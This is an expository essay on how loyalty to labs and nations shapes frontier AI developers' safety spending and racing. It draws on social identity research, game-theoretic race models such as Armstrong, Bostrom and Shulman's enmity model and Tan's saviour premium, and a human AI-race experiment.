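# How organisational and national identity shape safety investment and racing in AI development

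## What identity is and how it can reach a safety decision

People who build or govern artificial intelligence (AI) belong to companies, professions and countries, and many of them care how those groups fare. Social psychologists call it identification when people treat membership of a group as part of who they are, so that its success or failure feels like their own. Such loyalties may affect how much AI developers spend on making their systems safe and how fast they move. The developers discussed here are mostly frontier labs, the companies or company units that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

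### A decision to wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, where, by Amodei's account, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei called the delays costly.

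OpenAI had made a similar choice about a release two months earlier. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers voiced concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar."

Loyalty could affect decisions like these in several ways. Engineers who have spent months on a model may want to release it before a rival's, even if they get no bonus for it. A safety researcher may keep a doubt to herself to avoid letting colleagues down, or raise it because she thinks of her lab as one that takes safety seriously. An executive may believe that every week his lab delays helps a more careless competitor. Loyalty to a country could also play a part. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei argued against stopping AI development altogether, partly because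 "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Favouring a group when nothing is at stake

Realistic conflict theory, an older theory in psychology, traced hostility between groups to conflicts of interest. Its best-known evidence is the Robbers Cave experiment, in which two groups of boys at an Oklahoma summer camp spent a week apart and then competed in a tournament. The groups began calling each other names and fighting. But only one group could win the tournament, so the contest itself could explain the hostility.

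Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to see what would remain if the groups were not competing. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. The experimenters asked participants aged 14 and 15 to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group he or she belonged to, claiming that the answers determined the groups when in fact they were assigned at random. Each participant then divided money between two other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and kept none of it. Psychologists call these minimal groups because they had no history, contact or quarrel.

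The participants chose from a row of paired payments. One row ran from 7 points for a member of the in-group (the group a person counts as "us") and 1 for a member of the out-group ("them"), up to 19 for the in-group and 25 for the out-group. Each step up the row gave the in-group member one more point and the out-group member two more. Participants who wanted the most for their own side should therefore have picked 19 and 25, while those who wanted the biggest lead should have picked 7 and 1. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016) gives a milder example from the middle of the range, choosing 11 and 9 over 12 and 11, which gives the in-group one point less but doubles its lead.

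*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) studied how people divided money between members of their own group and another group. The clearest influence on their choices was the wish to put their own group as far ahead as possible, even where this meant giving up other advantages. Their own group's profit had some effect, but the total paid to both recipients had no significant effect.

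Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, built social identity theory on results of this kind. They define social identity as the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, they argue, so they want their groups to compare well with others. Tajfel and Turner expected the pressure to stand apart to be stronger between more comparable groups. In a later experiment they describe, children divided payments large enough to matter to them. The wish to maximise the difference between the groups' payments was still the strongest influence, and the children were less fair to a group whose performance they could compare with their own. Frontier labs that are a few months apart and build much the same product look like very comparable groups.

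A developer who would rather be ahead in a more dangerous world than level in a safer one resembles a participant who chooses 11 for their own group and 9 for the other over 12 and 11. It is less clear how far the experiments apply to AI development. Fairness also strongly guided the allocations, as Otten notes, and participants put a lead above their group's profit only in some instances. Some critics suspect that participants favoured their own group because they expected its members to return the favour, which would be ordinary self-interest. Otten also reports that the bias becomes unreliable when people hand out punishments instead of rewards, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe later findings on this point as mixed. This matters for AI because cutting safety work spreads a risk of harm, and people who divide rewards unfairly may not distribute harm the same way.

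Other findings suggest that the effect could be stronger in a workplace than in laboratory experiments. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review of four decades of studies, which found that discrimination rose when people believed they had chosen their group or shared a fate with it. It also rose after prompts about loyalty, competition or the other side's immorality, and fell after appeals to equality. Employees of a frontier lab have chosen their group, and those who own stock in it also share its fate. A more recent study found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though the strength varied.

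### Loyalty as part of a person's payoff

Economists needed a way to put this into a model of choice. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, proposed that a person's payoff includes gains and losses from acting, or failing to act, as a member of her group should. They call this part of the payoff identity utility. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, applied the idea to employees with one line of notation:

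$$U = \ln y - e + I_c - t_c\,|e^*(c) - e|$$

Here $y$ is the employee's income and $e$ is her effort, which she would rather avoid. She places herself in a category $c$, such as loyal insider or indifferent outsider, and gains $I_c$ simply from belonging to it. An ideal member of the category would make the effort $e^*(c)$. The last term is her discomfort at departing from that ideal, scaled by $t_c$.

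Suppose a manager asks an engineer to skip a week-long safety test so that a model can ship on time. Let $e$ be 1 if she runs the test and 0 if she skips it. In this invented example, running the test lowers her utility by 1 through effort and by another 1 through a lost bonus, so on pay and effort alone she skips it. Now suppose that she thinks of herself first as a safety engineer, that a good safety engineer finishes her tests, and that $t_c$ is 3. Skipping the test now lowers her utility by 3 and running it lowers it by 2, so she runs it. If $t_c$ were 1, she would feel bad about skipping the test but skip it anyway. If she instead thinks of herself as a member of a team that always ships on time, running the test lowers her utility by 5, including 3 for letting the team down, so she skips it.

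Whether identifying with a group helps or harms safety depends on what the group expects of its members. If a lab expects employees to refuse to ship untested models, its most loyal engineers will insist on testing.

Companies can influence both the norm and the attachment. Akerlof and Kranton show that a worker who identifies with the firm needs smaller differences in pay to work hard, so a firm may gain by spending money to build that identification. They expect this to be most worthwhile where effort is hard to observe and critical to results. Safety testing fits that description rather well, since a careless test and a thorough one can produce the same report. Their model also allows for loyalty to a workgroup within the firm. Close supervision makes workers see the supervisor as one of "them", while looser supervision lets a group form with its own standards, which may conflict with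 what management wants. A safety team inside a fast-moving lab could be such a group.

*Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society, agrees that narrow economic rationality leaves out too much, but finds it inadequate to just add identity to the utility function. It suggests that people may absorb whole systems of emotion from the culture they develop in. If that is right, a utility function misses how identity affects what people notice before they weigh their options. An engineer who has absorbed her lab's confidence, for example, may never see an odd test result as a warning, and so never weigh a bonus against her conscience.

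### Several loyalties in one person

The engineer can be loyal to more than her team. Akerlof and Kranton allow one person to belong to several categories at once, and someone at Google DeepMind might count herself a member of the lab, an employee of its parent company, a computer scientist, a British citizen and a human being. Each category has a different in-group and out-group. An Anthropic employee thinking about market share sees a rival lab in San Francisco as "them", but may see it as "us" when thinking about China. At an international conference, the in-group changes again to include Chinese researchers as fellow scientists.

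Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, warned of national "teams" in AI. He argued that in-group and out-group thinking had intensified as competition grew, and that developers had come to see competitors as enemies or at least as threats. He thought they could turn the race into cooperation only by giving up this way of thinking. He made this argument without measuring how attached anyone was to their group.

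Loyalty to humanity is harder to picture, but OpenAI's charter contains something like it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the clause in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. An employee who cares only that the technology turns out well would lose little if OpenAI kept that promise, but one whose pride rests on OpenAI getting there first would have to give up the goal they have been working toward.

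### Safety investment and the AI race

Safety investment means the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer gives to making a system safe, including any delay to its training or release. An AI race is a competition in which being first is valuable enough to tempt developers to give up some of that investment for speed. Felstead cites an account that describes such a race as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that it does better by defecting. Two companies indifferent to each other could still end up in such a race, and any effect of identity would be in addition to these incentives.

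Such an effect is hard to detect because outsiders can hardly tell how much each lab invests in safety. Anthropic supplied some figures along with its delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company had moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment (making a system's behaviour accord with human values and intentions) and monitoring, and was now shifting well over 100 to those areas. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and begun testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help improve later ones.

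These are a company's reports about itself, and they are hard to quantify. A hundred people could be a large or small share of the relevant staff. Securing a model against theft protects both the public and a trade secret. Alignment work can make a product both safer and more pleasant to use, and a lab that wants to look careful has an incentive to count all of it as safety work. Delays are also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the company knows when the model would otherwise have been ready. Some outsiders do get access. Anthropic, for example, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. But METR came by invitation, and the estimate that WPXI reports from its review concerns how fast the company's models improve, not how much the company spends on making them safe.

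### Telling loyalty from interest

Identity could reach a safety decision by any of these routes:

- caring who wins, which at its worst becomes enmity, where a rival's safe success feels like a loss;
- believing that one's own side would be the safer winner, which supplies an extra reason to be first (a "saviour premium");
- staying silent out of loyalty, or else using voice (objecting from within) or exit (leaving);
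- seeing a foreign rival as a threat, whether from attachment to one's own country or from a wish that it dominate others, and retelling AI development as a contest that one nation must win;
- identifying with a profession or with humanity at large, and accepting a cost on behalf of people outside one's own firm.

Each of these can also be explained without identity. An employee who owns shares in her lab and speaks up for it may love the lab or may be protecting her savings. An official who wants his country to lead in AI may be a nationalist or may have judged the military risks correctly. The engineer who cuts the test would act the same way for her team as for a bonus.

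Acts of restraint are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but caution and the owners' interest may have coincided. Beaumont points out that OpenAI's announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to account for the misuse of its models. Hagendorff makes the same point about Google's earlier withdrawal from Project Maven, a military project, after its employees protested. He warns against underestimating the commercial cost of a damaged reputation as a reason for the withdrawal.

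Surveys of loyalty do not establish cause and effect either. Akerlof and Kranton report a 1991 survey of American employees in which 90 per cent said they were proud to work for their organisation and 78 per cent said that its values resembled their own. They concede that the answers do not show why. Firms may have cultivated these feelings, workers may have chosen employers who already shared their values, or workers may have adopted the firm's values to feel at ease with their choice. Tajfel and Turner also accept that real conflicts of interest strengthen people's identification with their own group, so a lab in a fierce commercial race would tend to have loyal staff even if their loyalty did not make the lab move faster.

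Tajfel and Turner also distinguish competition over something of value from competition over which group is better, and note that the two mostly occur together outside the laboratory. They suggest telling them apart by how the losers behave: a group deprived of a prize should stay hostile, while one that has lost a fair contest of merit may come to respect the winner. This test is little help with AI labs, because a lab that loses the lead usually loses money too. Better evidence comes from cases that separate loyalty from financial interest, such as an employee who gives up shares in order to object, or an experiment that holds the payments fixed and changes only who the rival is.

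## How race models turn hostility between rivals into lower safety

Several researchers have modelled AI development as a game in which each developer chooses how careful to be, knowing that care slows it down and that its rivals face the same choice. They can then change only how much the developers mind losing to each other and work out how this affects safety, which nobody can do with real labs.

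The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016.

### A race with a number for hostility

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's system then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

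Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. This maximum determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities can differ by at most half a point but hardly matters if they can differ by ten.

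Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. They begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to AI research, where people know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

Suppose that every team has chosen the same $s$, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

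- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$.
- Winning is worth $s$ to it, and watching a rival win is worth $s(1-e)$, so the difference is $se$. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
- It would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases its system is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

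$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Safety cannot go above 1, so the teams take every precaution whenever $\mu$ is at least $en$. Otherwise the probability of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

With $\mu$ set to 1, two teams at full enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The risk falls to 33 per cent at an enmity of 0.75 and to zero at 0.5. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 still run a 60 per cent risk. In this formula, halving the enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams.

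The results change when teams can see each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$ in capability and chooses safety $s$. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth $s(1-e)$ to it, or lower its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$ and win, which is worth about $s - \Delta$. It does better by overtaking whenever $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader must keep its safety no higher than that to stay ahead. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity $e$ is 0.5, and only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

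The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with $\mu = 1$.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers risk however much teams know about capabilities, but it helps most when they know nobody's and least when they know only their own. Two moderately hostile teams run no risk when they know neither team's capability, but a 42 per cent risk when they know both. Frontier labs compare their models on public tests, so they are probably closer to knowing every team's capability than to knowing none.

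Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 but leave them out of their analysis. At an enmity of 1.2, for example, a team would value a rival's success at −0.2, which is lower than the value of a disaster, so it would rather the rival's system failed catastrophically than worked.

To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

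### Why a capable laggard is dangerous

The teams in this model choose once and then find out who has won. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) instead models two states that race over many rounds and can choose to wait.

Each state starts at one of three levels of technical knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. It can wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. From the second level, a state can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is safe, which makes waiting worthwhile. The winner gets 0, the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is enmity, and both get −1 in a disaster. This is the scale Armstrong and colleagues use, with 1 subtracted from each payoff,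 and $e$ is again kept below 1.

Most features of the race can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the other features. Making the technology safer, for instance, sometimes raises the overall risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Slightly above 17 per cent, the laggard holds back. A safety advance that cut the risk per attempt from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore lead the laggard to deploy and make the race more dangerous. At higher enmity, the states are already willing to deploy, so the same advance is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

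Enmity is the exception, because raising it either increases the risk of disaster or makes no difference. Stafford and colleagues measured the risk in the safest available equilibrium, so this result does not depend on the two states coordinating badly.

They also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, depending on the level of enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's inferior technology performs. When this product is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk. When it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so the danger grows as the gap closes. When it is high, the laggard uses the technology it has despite the risk, and catching up makes it more careful because it can then get the same performance more safely. They proved this pattern only under certain conditions, such as a low risk from cautious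 deployment, but their numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

They compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader has a good chance without cheating. A runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. A leader who expects this may also take more risks, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

A laggard needs a reason to trade safety for speed, though. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would do so to catch up with a new American weapon, but think that Russia might. Both countries would be equally far behind, but Britain would mind an American victory much less.

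### Where enmity comes from

The modellers chose the values of $e$ and did not measure it in a real lab or government. It is the ratio of what a developer loses if a rival wins safely to what it loses in a disaster, so it can be high even when the two groups don't dislike each other. Owners who would lose three quarters of their fortune if a rival won safely, and all of it in a disaster, have an enmity of 0.75 even if they like the rival's founders. A defence minister who expects the other side to use its AI for blackmail could reach the same figure without any national pride. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe enmity as "equally a measure" of how desperate the competitors are to win.

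Enmity is a ratio, so it also depends on how bad people think the disaster would be. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes how physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Although he was facing a deeply hated rival, his statement implies an enmity of almost zero because he was comparing defeat with extinction. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was below about three in a million.

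The same reasoning makes enmities above 1 more plausible. If the accident is a leak of customers' data, many firms would rather suffer it than lose their market to a competitor.

Identity can add to enmity that money or security has already created, and this raises the risk of disaster much more in a race that would otherwise have been safe than in one that was already dangerous. Suppose that money alone puts enmity at 0.5, and that pride and dislike of the rival raise it to 0.75. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk rises from zero to 33 per cent with two teams, and from 60 to 73 per cent with five.

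### Races between developers who bear no grudge

A race can be dangerous even if the developers don't mind their rivals doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs, and those payoffs don't include any feelings about rivals. Careful developers move at normal speed and give up part of their payoff to take precautions. Careless ones move faster, by a factor of $v$, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The probability of that setback is $p$ for developers who never take precautions.

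When the prize is large and close, careless developers reach it $v$ times sooner, but a setback costs them the prize with probability $p$, so carelessness is better for everyone only if $v(1-p)$ is more than 1. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being careful once the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness spreads as long as the risk is below $1 - 1/(3v)$, or 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between 33 and 78 per cent the dilemma zone, where the population ends up careless even though everyone would be better off careful. Adding developers who start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move does not change these thresholds. When the prize is far off, careful developers and copiers take over unless the risk of a setback and the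 chance of being caught are both low.

Economists have since reached similar conclusions about companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

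Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI companies may ask for regulation because common rules would relieve them of this pressure. So a chief executive's call for regulation is weak evidence that he cares about people outside his company.

Polborn's earlier model gives a different result for how the number of rivals affects risk. In that model, every player ends up with a product, and the least careful player determines the risk for all. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, risk is highest with two rivals, because with more players a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. The level of caution in equilibrium depends only on the player who most wants to win, since everyone else has to match that player. If AI competition works this way, the average loyalty of people in the industry matters less than the ambition of its most determined member.

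*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A developer who believes that its own system would be safer than a rival's has an extra reason to be first, called the saviour premium.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) considers three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It tries to work out how much each of two incentives makes the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. The first is an externality, since each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives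 early.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to finish and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Removing only the contest lowers the chance to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. But the contest's share depends on the order of removal. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 per cent over the two orders. In a milder scenario, where the racing labs run a 25 per cent risk, that average falls to 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

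These figures come from a calibration, not from measurements of what drives actual labs. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. If real labs also race because their staff want to beat a rival lab, this method would count that desire as part of the commercial prize. The contest's share is therefore best read as including everything that makes a lab want to be ahead, including any effect of identity.

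In the calculation, if one lab almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

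The effect of openness on a race depends on what labs disclose. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know how far ahead or behind they are. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they immediately published all their capability findings. A lab that publishes its findings gives away its lead, while one that reveals only its position keeps the lead and shows rivals how much they need to catch up. In practice, publication would still leave some of the race in place, because labs release some findings late and keep others private.

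### When being careful pays

If carelessness can spread without hostility, it is natural to ask what would make care rational. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered this while working at OpenAI. They identify five conditions that help companies to cooperate on safety:

- they trust each other to be careful;
- they gain a lot if everyone is careful;
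- a company that is careful alone does not lose much;
- a company that is careless alone does not gain much;
- they all lose a lot if everyone is careless.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two labs get 8 points each if both are careful and 3 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 1 and the careless lab gets 7. A lab should be careful if it is sure its rival will be, because 8 is more than 7, but careless if it expects its rival to be careless, because 3 is more than 1. The two choices are equally good when the lab thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful, so anything that raises its trust above that level makes being careful the better choice.

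Now suppose the lab also enjoys being ahead, and each point of lead is worth an extra quarter of a point to it. If it is careless while its rival is careful, it leads by 6, so its payoff rises from 7 to 8.5. That is more than the 8 it gets when both are careful, so the lab would now be careless even if it trusted its rival completely. It would give up a point of its own to be ahead, much like the participants in Tajfel's minimal-group experiments.

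The example goes against an assumption Askell and colleagues make, because a wish to beat a particular rival is a motive other than profit that makes cooperation harder. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, and regard this as a worst case. They argue that other motives will generally favour responsible development and rarely work against it. This is plausible for the motive they have in mind, a wish to benefit people and not harm them.

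Askell and colleagues propose four ways to make cooperation more likely: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Joint research might also weaken the sense that another lab's staff are "them", though Askell and colleagues do not base their argument on this. They also warn that their analysis assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many markets latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and a company that expects this has less reason to hurry.

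### An experiment with people instead of equations

There is little direct evidence on whether real people race like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them up as competing technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who were level split it.

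Players who chose Unsafe and then won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent cap had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants were no more careful under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Participants did choose Unsafe more often under the 10 per cent cap, but the researchers added that group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

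They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponent. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, this link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

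The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move ($p = 0.048$) and not significant when it did not ($p = 0.113$). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. The pattern resembles the frustrated laggard of Stafford and colleagues, but a study designed to test it is still needed. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

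The setback also affected only the player who took the risk. Most worries about AI races concern harm to other people, and participants might have been more or less careful if their risk-taking could also have set back their opponent.

The experiment's most important limitation for studying identity is that it did not vary who the opponent was. Every participant faced another company under the same competitive rules. Participants who copied an Unsafe move might have acted out of resentment, or they might have been responding sensibly to a competitor who was gaining speed. The results therefore show that people often race when it benefits them, but not whether they race harder against a group they dislike.

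A further treatment could test this by changing only what participants learn about their opponent, while keeping the payments, the steps and the risk of a setback the same. Before the race, participants would choose between paintings, as in Tajfel's experiments, and the researchers would then assign them at random to one of two groups. Some would race against a member of their own group, some against a member of the other group, and some against a person whose group they did not know. A second version could use nationality, which matters more to people, but people also already have beliefs about how foreigners behave.

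The opening round would be the most informative, because players have not yet seen a move to copy. The 90 per cent cap would suit the test best. According to the researchers' analysis, the best strategy under that cap is to start Safe and then copy the opponent, so hostility could change how people open. Under the lower caps, Unsafe is already the better opening. The new experiment would have to be larger, since reliably detecting a small effect takes about 400 people in each group, and the existing one had between 97 and 136.

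Participants would also need to say before each round what they expected their opponent to do. If they chose Unsafe more often against the other group while expecting the same behaviour from it as from their own, they would be taking extra risks just to stop the other group from winning, which is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If they chose Unsafe because they expected the other group to cheat, the cause would be mistrust, and letting each side check on the other might help more than making them like each other.

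## The belief that one's own lab is the safer winner

A developer can also want to win without disliking its rivals. If its staff believe their system would be safer than anyone else's, they may see building it first as a way to protect everyone. Such a lab can race even if it would be glad to see a rival succeed safely, because it doubts the rival's system would be safe.

### How fear of a disaster can speed up deployment

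David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, models this incentive in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two developers race to deploy an advanced AI system. The leader pays $I$ to deploy. With probability $\pi$ its system is safe, and the leader wins a prize $V$ while the follower wins nothing. Otherwise the system causes a disaster and both developers lose $D$.

The cost of a disaster cancels out if both systems are equally safe. Tan then supposes that a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability $\pi_{self}$ and its rival's with a lower probability, $\pi_{rival}$. Its expected payoffs from leading ($L$) and following ($F$) are:

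$$L = \pi_{self}V - (1-\pi_{self})D - I$$

$$F = -(1-\pi_{rival})D$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

$$L - F = \pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

The last term is the saviour premium, the harm that the developer expects to prevent by deploying before its rival. The developer goes first if the prize is larger than:

$$V^* = \frac{I - D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})}{\pi_{self}}$$

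In an invented example, deploying costs 2, and a developer puts its own chance of being safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. If a disaster cost nothing, the developer would need a prize of 2.5 to justify going first. If a disaster costs 10, the saviour premium (the 0.1 difference in safety times the cost of a disaster) is 1, and the prize needed falls to 1.25. If a disaster costs 20, the premium covers the whole cost of deploying, and the developer would go first even with no prize. So among developers who think they are safer than their rivals, those who expect a disaster to be worst have the strongest reason to deploy first.

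This depends on the rival deploying if the developer does not. If the rival would wait, holding back carries no risk, and the worse the possible disaster, the more reluctant the developer is to deploy.

| Cost of a disaster | Prize needed if the rival will deploy anyway | Prize needed if the rival will wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.5 |

Often the developer will not know whether its rival will deploy. In this example, deploying carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while waiting carries a 30 per cent risk multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Fear of a disaster therefore speeds the developer up if it puts that chance above two-thirds and slows it down if it puts the chance lower. A lab's decision depends as much on whether it thinks its rivals can be stopped as on whether it thinks they are careless.

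The formula also assumes that hurrying does not make the developer's own system less safe. Elsewhere in the model, Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, $\tau$, according to $\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. By that equation, a developer at 0.8 that cut its research time by a quarter would drop to 0.7 and lose its advantage over the rival. If it cut the time by 35 per cent, it would drop to about 0.65, making it more dangerous than the rival, and with a disaster loss of 10 it would need a prize of 3.8 instead of 1.25.

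Tan's race also ends as soon as one side deploys, whereas real labs keep releasing models after a rival has released one. Suppose the developer deploys a system with a 20 per cent risk to prevent the danger from a rival's system, which carries an independent 30 per cent risk. If the rival later deploys anyway, the combined risk is 44 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the developer had not deployed.

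### A series of safer labs

OpenAI's founders made much the same argument before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that OpenAI published or that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab in which a foundation would own the technology and safety would be "a first-class requirement".

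Musk gave a more personal account when he testified in 2026. He said that OpenAI came about essentially because of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he had an interest in how the court saw its founding, but the emails from 2015 and 2016 support his claim that he distrusted Google.

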